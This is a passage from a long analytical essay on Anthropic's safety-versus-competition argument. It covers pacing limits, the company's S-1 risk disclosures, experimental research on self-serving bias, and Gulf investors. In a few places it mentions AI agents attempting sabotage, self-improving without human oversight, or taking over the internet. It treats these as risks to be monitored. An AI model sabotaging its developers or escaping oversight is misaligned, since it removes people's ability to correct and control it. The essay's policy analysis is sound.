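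Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause. US law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as almost automatically illegal, regardless of its effects. Lawfare points out that a joint pause takes this form, though the legal risk depends on its design. One proposed scheme would have each developer pause when its own model fails a test for dangerous abilities. But antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own.

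In November Anthropic went a little further on its own. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Until then, staff must use older models for that work, which gives them some time to find faults in the new model before it can influence its successors. Amodei said the delay could grow, but for now it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of everyone, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. This gap is roughly what would be expected from Anthropic's argument, since a company that fears losing its lead will accept a short wait by itself but a long one only if its rivals must wait too.

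### Measuring progress for a shared limit

Companies that agree to a joint limit also need a way to measure it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each company not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. For example, the companies might promise not to train a model below a certain loss until their monitors caught 99% of staged attempts at sabotage.

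Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

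A limit on computing power would have a different weakness, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought that such gains were a very large part of the speed-up in AI research, and preferred loss to compute for this reason. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Amodei named it as a possible source of embedded evaluators.)

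Shared limits would leave less room for motivated reasoning, because companies would set them before anyone knew which product they would delay. Critics want Anthropic to say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and shared limits come closest to meeting that demand. But Kaplan's post was a contribution to a discussion, and by early December Anthropic had not committed to accepting any particular loss.

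In this exchange, OpenAI published its figures first, even though doing so did it some harm, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that this was more than Anthropic had done. Anthropic followed within weeks. In the race to the top, a rival can evidently lead Anthropic to raise its standards too. That is good for safety, but it weakens the case that Anthropic has to be in front. Amodei accepts that a company can have this influence from behind, though he thinks the influence is weaker then.

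### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 between Amodei's two essays on pacing, so its lawyers and its chief executive described the same dangers to different audiences within a few weeks of each other.

| Subject | Public statements | S-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | By September 2027 a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
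| Growth | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" |
| AI-driven AI research | Companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Cost of caution | Anthropic has given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its lead | Directors must balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose |

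Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He also thought the company understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

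His complaint about danger is only partly fair. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the filing's phrase about existential risks, which is blunt for a company selling shares. Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called them the wildest in the history of stock market listings.

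Length is a poor measure of candor, though, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages of risks concern ordinary matters such as keeping key staff. Mowshowitz's point about tone is better supported. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that models might advance too fast for adequate safety measures. Anthropic listed the possible consequences as safety incidents, regulation, harm to its reputation and damage to its business.

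In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes much the same complaint and thinks AI companies should publish a second prospectus about risks to everyone else. An S-1 exists to inform investors, so its emphasis on their losses doesn't prove that Anthropic cares little about other people's losses. For the same reason, the filing is a poor guide to how dangerous the company thinks AI is.

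The complaint about costs also needs qualifying, because Anthropic set out its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover page, so nobody who bought shares can say the company promised to maximize profit. Mowshowitz's own commentary has a section headed "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". But a company with a duty to balance profit against public benefit could give up a great deal of profit or almost none. Amodei made a much stronger claim in November, that Anthropic had often given up large parts of its commercial lead.

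The sharpest contrast is over AI-driven research. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in the S-1 as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, whereas Kaplan and Amodei warn against letting that process run unchecked. These positions are compatible if people keep control of the loop, but someone has to decide how much control is enough. The work is already well advanced. In June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

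Mowshowitz also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait and a delay to its next model, which count somewhat against this. Both steps are small compared with what Amodei wants from the whole industry, so the prediction, though not strictly correct, was largely right about how little Anthropic would do alone.

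### What would make the argument recommend stopping

Even if every step of Anthropic's argument is true, the argument can justify every expansion so far. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one critic's account, in which Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that by its own description did push the frontier. The argument also supports this change, since a company with better models can do better research and has more influence, and the same reasoning would support the next expansion.

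The argument compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it. If new evidence raised the risk of catastrophe to 60% if Anthropic leaves the race and 55% if it stays, staying would still look better. The same would be true at 95% and 90%. As long as rivals would carry on and Anthropic is a little more careful than they are, the argument supports building at any level of danger.

Amodei does not go that far. He wrote in November that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not follow from the race to the top, because rivals could still take the lead. It makes more sense if stopping would change what rivals and governments do, since they would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a business worth over a trillion dollars because its product was too dangerous.

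Three possible findings should change the argument's conclusion. The first is that Anthropic speeds up its rivals more than it makes them safer. The company could look for this by recording how soon rivals copy its safety practices and how soon they match its new models. The second is that a joint slowdown has become possible, because a careless developer would not then take the lead. The third is that governments would respond to a unilateral halt by restraining all other developers. Nobody can measure any of these precisely, and the people who must estimate them have an interest in the answer.

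Amodei's views on timing make critics more suspicious. He thinks a pause would have been premature in 2023, and he now considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He may be right both times, but it is hard to find a date when, by his reasoning, Anthropic should have halted. He did, however, change his mind about speed after AI research accelerated and OpenAI's agents carried out attacks, and he named both developments publicly.

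Even an unbiased Anthropic might be wrong about what safety requires. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks very good if the safety problems are hard but can be solved with care and competent engineering. If they are much harder than that, being the most careful company in the race may not be enough.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Anthropic's defenders reply that a company driven by money would never have called for slower AI development weeks before selling shares to investors who wanted fast growth. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked about how awkward it is to tell investors that "we might cause the end of civilization".

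That article followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who said frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that no bank would want such headlines before a listing and that companies pay to suppress them. This is a good reason to think the employees were sincere. It is weaker evidence that the company's official statements were sincere, because its leaders could choose when to make them and how to word them.

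The opposite charge is that Anthropic's warnings help sell its product. A warning that Claude may soon improve itself also implies that Claude is extraordinarily capable. The June figures on code, for example, were evidence for a possible loss of control, but they would have looked just as natural in a sales presentation to software companies. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reported that critics called the June post cover for the listing. Quartz made a similar point about an earlier essay in which Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", saying that the essay also read as a positioning statement.

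There is little sign in the stock market that calling for a slowdown has cost Anthropic much so far. Investors bought a record quantity of its shares two months after Amodei's first call to slow down. On 30 November, when he announced the waiting period and the training delay, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. They had fallen below the listing price of $83 the week before. That morning's rise could have had many causes, and some investors may have been relieved that the delays were so short.

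An insincere company could easily call for a slowdown on the condition that everyone else slows down too, but it would be much less willing to let outsiders inspect its training and report problems, because it could not control what they found. Anthropic's use of outside evaluators is therefore better evidence of good faith than its essays, provided that it leaves the evaluators free to publish findings that embarrass it.

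## What research finds about money and judgment

The personal argument against Anthropic depends on the assumption that people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor without noticing. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on students, lawyers and auditors. In a typical experiment, researchers give everyone the same evidence, randomly assign them to opposing sides, and pay them to judge accurately. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference between the groups' judgments must come from the side they are on. If the groups' judgments differ, at least one group must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

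### Two sides of one lawsuit

The best-known experiments use a traffic accident. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material, and a guess within $5,000 earned a bonus. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money.

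Some pairs learned their roles before reading the papers, and others only after reading and guessing. In a sample of 94, the gap between the two sides' guesses was about $25,500 wider among those who knew their roles from the start. That difference was more than four-fifths of the judge's actual award, $30,560, which they were trying to guess.

The timing suggests that people become biased while reading, as they decide which facts matter. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, Paese and Yonker (2001) also varied when people learned their role, in a wage dispute. Negotiators' views of a fair settlement were most one-sided when they knew their role before reading about the dispute.

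The original study probably overestimated the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, put the effect on guesses about the judge at 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) in 1995 and 0.39 in the replication. Hippel and Hoeppner called their replication successful, although one of their statistical tests, on how often pairs settled, favored no effect.

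In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found that being assigned a side strongly biased students' predictions, even with no money at stake. He had 391 law students stage a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, in which sides were assigned randomly or alphabetically. More than half of those who spoke for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who spoke against it. The students who played judges fell in between. Most students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less.

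Spamann's result complicates the case against Anthropic, because if arguing for a position for 40 minutes can change what people believe, an employee who has defended the company for years could be biased without owning any shares. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because people in earlier experiments stayed biased after their role ended, when they no longer had any reason to favor their old side. They may have built a coherent story and then found it hard to undo.

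### Auditors and debaters

An auditor is a closer match for someone who judges the safety of an employer's products. The client pays the auditor and wants a favorable opinion, while outsiders rely on that opinion being honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

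The difference is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed no statistically significant effect. But the assignment was only a sentence or two on paper. The auditors also had good reason to be strict, because Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm they had recently left, had collapsed after a criminal conviction. The consent form even told them the study was about "auditor independence and bias".

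In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people believed their own biased judgments. They recruited 112 members of the public and students, half of whom acted as buyers and sellers of a fictional company and half as their advisers. After advising their clients, each adviser gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 extra if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers had nothing to gain by slanting these estimates, so they had probably come to believe them.

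The advisers knew they were somewhat biased but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

Moore and colleagues paid advisers in three different ways. Some received a flat fee, others earned more if their client got a better price, and the rest hoped that the client would reward them with future business. The payment scheme made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates, and even those on a flat fee leaned toward their clients. Moore and colleagues concluded that having to answer to a client mattered more than money. However, this was a weak test of money, because the study split only 56 advisers among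 three payment schemes and two roles, and the sums were a few dollars.

There is better evidence that a commission can change what people believe. Schwardmann and colleagues review an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017) in which some of the 99 participants earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. When these participants later chose an investment for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick the one they had been paid to recommend, which suggests they had come to believe their own advice.

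Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether such effects survive among skilled people in a natural setting by studying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers assigned each team a side at random and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was about how many people in Britain thought open borders did more harm than good. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning a cash prize.

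After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side would win. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments barely changed this, and much of the gap on the facts remained the next day. On average, the effects were about a fifth as large as those in the laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have designed laboratory tasks to leave plenty of room for bias, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects.

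### Industry-funded medical research

In medicine, companies pay for much of the research on their own products, and the profits can be enormous. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices. They did the review for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

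Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies of a drug were favorable, this ratio would imply about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results only 0.83 times as often, although this estimate rests on just six papers. Lundh and colleagues could not say how much larger the claimed benefits were because the 19 papers on that question reported their figures too differently to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

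Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random. Companies may choose to test drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case some of the favorable results would be correct. They can also choose a weak competitor for comparison, measure the outcome most likely to look good, or leave disappointing results unpublished. An unbiased researcher could carry out such a study perfectly and still produce a misleading result. The evidence from medicine is therefore more relevant to incentive capture than to motivated reasoning.

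Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks of a study's quality could not explain the difference. A co-author, Lisa Bero, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". An AI company that tests its own models makes similar choices about which dangers to test for, how hard to try to provoke them, and what to publish. An outsider who finds no mistakes in the company's report has therefore ruled out only some of the ways money could have influenced it.

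### What Wall Street managers did with their own homes

The closest comparison outside the laboratory is the American housing bubble of the 2000s. Banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many people in the business earned large bonuses until house prices collapsed. A cynical explanation is that the bankers saw the crash coming and kept selling because others would bear the losses. Another is that they believed house prices were sound.

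Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested these explanations by using public property records to trace the bankers' own home purchases and sales. Their sample was about 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. For comparison, they also traced similar numbers of stock analysts who did not cover housing companies and lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. These groups were also well paid but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

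A mortgage manager who expected a crash could have protected himself by selling a home near the peak, or at least by not buying a second or more expensive one. On average, the managers did neither. They timed the market no better than the comparison groups, and some of them were especially keen to buy more property between 2004 and 2006. Their homes performed worse as investments than those of people who knew less about the business.

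This points to sincere error more than cynicism. A banker might lie to clients about house prices, but he would have no reason to act on that lie with his own money. Homes are an imperfect test because people need somewhere to live and moving is expensive, but those reasons apply much less to second homes. The study covered mid-level managers, and their chief executives may have known more.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong did not show that bonuses caused the managers' optimism. People who already trusted the housing market may have been more likely to take jobs in it, and colleagues may have reassured one another. The same difficulty arises at Anthropic, where people who think AI can be built safely are more likely to apply.

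Nobody can repeat the test on AI in quite the same way, because selling shares wouldn't protect anyone from a worldwide AI catastrophe as selling a house could protect a banker from a housing crash. An Anthropic employee's decision to keep her shares is some evidence of how she expects the business to do, but very little evidence of how dangerous she thinks the technology is.

Sincere error is in some ways harder to prevent than fraud. The threat of prison may deter a banker who knows that a security is worthless, but it has little effect on one who believes it is sound and is buying a holiday home on the same assumptions. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it. Amodei believes that AI safety work depends on leaders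 with sincere motivations, but sincerity does not seem to have kept the mortgage managers from error.

### What reduces the bias

Many of the obvious remedies have done badly in experiments.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people about the bias | Babcock and Loewenstein | No effect on the bias or on settlements |
| Reminding people to be neutral | Spamann | No detectable effect |
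| Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 | Schwardmann and colleagues | No clear effect |
| Long experience of debating | Schwardmann and colleagues | About half the bias on facts, but no less on which side would win |
| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff | Gap between the two sides' guesses of $4,676, compared with $21,783 without the list |

Warnings about bias seem to fail because people apply them to others rather than themselves. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune. Training an AI company's staff to recognize motivated reasoning could therefore mainly make them better at spotting it in their critics.

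Listing weaknesses worked much better. Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case again, with 98 business students in 49 pairs. They asked the students in some pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own side before making their guesses. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Stark and Milyavsky tested a similar exercise on 468 law students at 12 American universities and found that it reduced bias in their predictions of the outcome but not in their opinions of what was fair.

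An AI company could easily copy this exercise by having the people who want to release a model write the best case against releasing it. The exercise might work less well there, because the students had all the evidence in 27 pages and only had to notice what they had skipped, whereas the most serious weakness in an AI safety test may be that it misses a danger nobody has thought of.

People also judge more fairly before they learn what they stand to gain. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and others (2020), in which 900 online workers advised clients on investments. Workers who reviewed the investments before learning which one paid them a commission were less biased than those who reviewed them afterward. The two groups' beliefs about which investment a client would prefer differed by about 34 percentage points.

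Anthropic's employees know who employs them, but the company could get some of the same benefit in other ways. It could ask outside experts to grade test results without telling them which company built the model. It could also decide what a result would mean before running the test, as critics have asked. Although its managers would still know they owned shares, they would make that decision before knowing which answer would help the next release.

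Accountability can help or hurt judgment, depending on the audience. People who expect to justify themselves to an audience with known views tend to move toward those views. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favorable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. In their review of such research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and when their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they cannot guess.

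A safety team that reports to executives waiting to launch a product meets few of these conditions. The evaluators Anthropic has allowed to embed in the company are a better audience, as long as employees know they will have to explain their reasoning and cannot tell which answer the evaluators want.

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, and it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. Participants who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed less accurately than those who were not told.

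Cain, Loewenstein and Moore thought that advisers might feel freer to exaggerate once they had warned their listeners, or might exaggerate to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply. The advisers probably knew they were exaggerating, so the experiment is better evidence about slanted advice than about sincere bias. Similarly, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that investors cannot accurately allow for an auditor's conflicts of interest even when they know about them, according to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web.

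Anthropic's filings with the securities regulator describe many of its financial interests, and its critics would struggle to make their case without such information. But a reader who knows that Anthropic's leaders own shares still does not know how much less to trust what they say.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. The lecture notes in Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, put the accuracy bonus in the motorcycle case at $1 and list low stakes among the main reasons for caution. Bias cost the debaters about €2 on average when the prize was €50. A decision about an AI model can be worth billions. Larger stakes might strengthen the wish to believe that a model is safe, or they might make people check their work more carefully, and experiments with such small stakes can't show which.

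There is some evidence of self-serving judgment at higher stakes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes biased judgments of fairness in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. However, the negotiators had chosen their sides, so they may have held their views before they had a stake in the outcome.

Auditing also differs from AI safety research as a profession. Auditors can expect lawsuits if a client's accounts turn out to be false, and they usually have settled rules to follow. AI safety researchers have fewer rules, which leaves more room for bias, but many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI.

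Nobody appears to have run a direct experiment on how AI developers judge safety, although one would not be hard to design. Researchers could show the same test results to safety staff at several companies, telling a random half of each group that the model was their own company's and the other half that it was a competitor's. If people were more willing to release the model when they thought it was theirs, the difference would measure the bias directly. The release would be imaginary, though, so staff would probably feel less pressure than they would with a real one.

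The research so far supports a fairly strong claim about people in general and a weaker one about Anthropic. Having a side tends to change people's sincere beliefs, often within an hour, and they usually underestimate how much. Anthropic's staff are unlikely to be an exception. But the size of the effect varies greatly between settings, and in several of the best experiments the bias came more from people's roles than from money. Removing shareholders from safety decisions might therefore leave much of the bias in place if their replacements still worked for the company and identified with its success.

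### How much to discount a biased adviser

Probability theory can show how much a biased opinion is worth. In this invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that it is safe for a company to continue with a new model. She cannot examine the model herself, so she asks an adviser who can. An unbiased adviser and a biased one would give these answers:

| | Unbiased adviser | Biased adviser |
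| --- | --- | --- |
| Says "continue" if continuing is safe | 95% | 99% |
| Says "continue" if continuing is unsafe | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that continuing is safe after the adviser says "continue" | 88% | 74% |
| Chance that continuing is safe after the adviser says "stop" | 14% | 10% |

The first two rows are assumptions, and the last two follow from them. For the unbiased adviser:

- The chance that continuing is safe and the adviser says "continue" is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.
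- The chance that continuing is unsafe and the adviser still says "continue" is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.
- After hearing "continue", the outsider should therefore put the chance of safety at 0.665 ÷ (0.665 + 0.09), or about 88%.

For the biased adviser, the same steps give 0.693 ÷ (0.693 + 0.24), or about 74%. His reassurance raises the outsider's confidence by only 4 percentage points, compared with 18 for the unbiased adviser, because he would probably have said "continue" anyway.

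A warning from the biased adviser is stronger evidence of danger than one from the unbiased adviser. The biased adviser says "stop" in only 1% of safe cases and 20% of unsafe ones, so his warning lowers the chance of safety to 10%. The same warning from the unbiased adviser would lower it to 14%.

When the biased adviser says "continue", continuing is still safe in 74% of cases. His advice to continue is weak evidence of safety, so an outsider would be wrong to become more worried each time he gives it. To show that he was wrong about a particular model, she would need evidence about that model.

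Asking more people with the same interest helps less than it might seem. The outsider would need to hear "continue" from six biased advisers, each judging independently, to be as reassured as by one unbiased adviser. Six colleagues who share an office, an employer and a set of test results would not be enough, because they do not judge independently.

In practice, the outsider rarely knows how biased an adviser is. If she thinks he is equally likely to be either of the two advisers in the table, hearing "continue" should raise her estimate to about 80%. Because critics and defenders of Anthropic start with different opinions of the company, they can therefore hear the same reassurance, reason correctly, and still disagree about how safe its models are.

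A warning deserves more weight when the adviser gives up more by making it, so a decision to delay one of Anthropic's own models should count for more than Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down.

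## Gulf investors and other large backers

In July 2025, the magazine Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told staff why Anthropic would seek investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), two authoritarian monarchies. The message gave outsiders a rare look at how Anthropic's leaders weigh money against their principles. The decision was about fundraising, not the pace of development, but Amodei defended it with the familiar argument that staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money.

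### From the Saudi refusal to the Emirati investments

In early 2024, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of about 8% in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. According to a CNBC report based on unnamed sources and summarized by The Block, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and its executives cited national security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, the founders could reject a buyer but were not running the sale.

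The refusal did not cover the whole Gulf. CNBC also reported that Anthropic did not plan to object to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the UAE emirate of Abu Dhabi. A company linked to Mubadala, ATIC Third International Investment, then bought the largest part of FTX's stake for about $500 million. The proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers, so Anthropic received nothing. But an Abu Dhabi buyer now owned shares, and the founders had apparently had the right to stop the purchase, so it is too simple to say that Anthropic refused Gulf money in 2024 and accepted it in 2025.

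Anthropic itself began seeking Gulf investment in 2025. Six weeks after Amodei's message, it named the Qatar Investment Authority a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had previously ignored. The Qatari fund also joined the rounds of February and May 2026, according to the business news site Zawya.

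The main Emirati investor is MGX, a technology fund that Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42 founded in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). MGX co-led the February 2026 round with several others, and a GIC announcement (2026) lists it among the significant investors in the May round. It bought more shares at the listing.

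The announcements do not break down the rounds by investor, but later figures suggest the size of MGX's stake. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to its spokesperson. Anthropic was then worth about $1.75 trillion, so MGX must have owned more than 1.1% of it.

That is more than early reports implied. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's planned contribution to the February round at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million invested at that round's valuation could have grown at most 4.6 times by the first day's close, a gain of about $3 billion. MGX must therefore have invested much more, or bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, called Qatar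 the only known Middle Eastern backer before February, but that leaves out the FTX sale. Varghese says MGX already held a stake by then.

The Gulf funds have very little formal power over Anthropic. Even if all of MGX's shares carried votes, a stake of 1% or 2% would give it only about 1% of the general vote, because the founders' company controls 50.1%.

### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, over five times the total Anthropic had raised, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to this capital. Anthropic's rivals were already taking Gulf money. MGX was backing Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, and OpenAI planned to build a data center in Abu Dhabi.

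Amodei then distinguished between taking money and handing over technology. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A government with a data center on its territory can send soldiers to seize the machines or threaten to cut off the electricity. A passive shareholder has a claim on the company's profits but no access to its chips or models. He therefore wanted a purely financial investment with a narrow scope.

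He admitted that the plan would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about that, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, and replied that a company can, without contradiction, want a rule that binds everyone and decline to follow it alone once the rule has failed.

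A government that might invest again has what Amodei called "soft power", because a company hoping for more money finds it harder to refuse requests. He worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to some of the things he opposed. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them, which he thought was still many billions, and then "hold firm if they ask". Amodei came close to describing incentive capture that would affect his own decisions.

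Nine months earlier, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had written that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Passive investment does not contradict this plan, because a shareholder without control does not set the terms.

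But it fits awkwardly with the plan's purpose. Amodei wanted to keep authoritarian governments from becoming powerful through AI, and money is one way for them to do that. MGX can spend a $20 billion gain however it likes, and its co-founder G42 is building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Amodei's distinction between money and technology is therefore sound for any single transaction but weaker over time, since investors can use their profits to buy chips where export rules allow it.

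### Two readings of the decision

Critics think Anthropic revised a principle once it became expensive to keep. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses the company of a double standard on authoritarianism. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called on democracies to lead AI development and warned at length about the Chinese Communist Party, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Biddle concludes that Anthropic is as calculating and ethically flexible as its competitors.

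The critics' better argument is that Amodei's reasoning would also justify closer ties to the Gulf. He argued that rivals were already working closely with Gulf governments, that Anthropic would fall behind if it abstained, and that it could at least take part in a less objectionable way. Each of these points would also apply to hosting a small data center in Abu Dhabi, and then a larger one. Amodei himself described a race to the bottom in which companies gain by getting ever closer to the region. This is the reverse of the race to the top, because rivals' conduct was lowering Anthropic's standards.

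Defenders think Amodei weighed the costs openly and set a limit before anyone tested it. He named the benefits, the people who would profit from them and the pressure that might follow. In the motorcycle experiments, students who wrote down the weaknesses of their own side became much less biased, and Amodei did something similar in his message. But the students made their lists before forming a judgment, whereas he was explaining a decision he had already reached. Because he wrote the message for employees, it is better evidence of his real views than a press release would be, but it is still imperfect because he was clearly thinking about how the news would look outside the company.

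Both readings depend partly on whether Anthropic needed the money. Its later rounds and its listing attracted many other investors, and if the reports of hundreds of millions were right, MGX would have supplied at most about 3% of the February round. In hindsight, Anthropic could probably have stayed at the frontier without Gulf funds, but that was far from obvious in July 2025. A fast-growing company can easily underestimate how much money it will be able to raise, though reluctance to refuse the money would also make that mistake more likely.

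### Whether the limits held

Anthropic's statements before and after the money arrived offer a rough test of Amodei's promise to hold firm. In April 2025 the company backed a federal rule that limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including Qatar and the UAE. It even asked the government to reduce the number of chips the rule let these countries buy without a license. The Trump administration scrapped the rule the following month. The position was principled, but it also suited Anthropic commercially, because rivals had closer ties to the Gulf.

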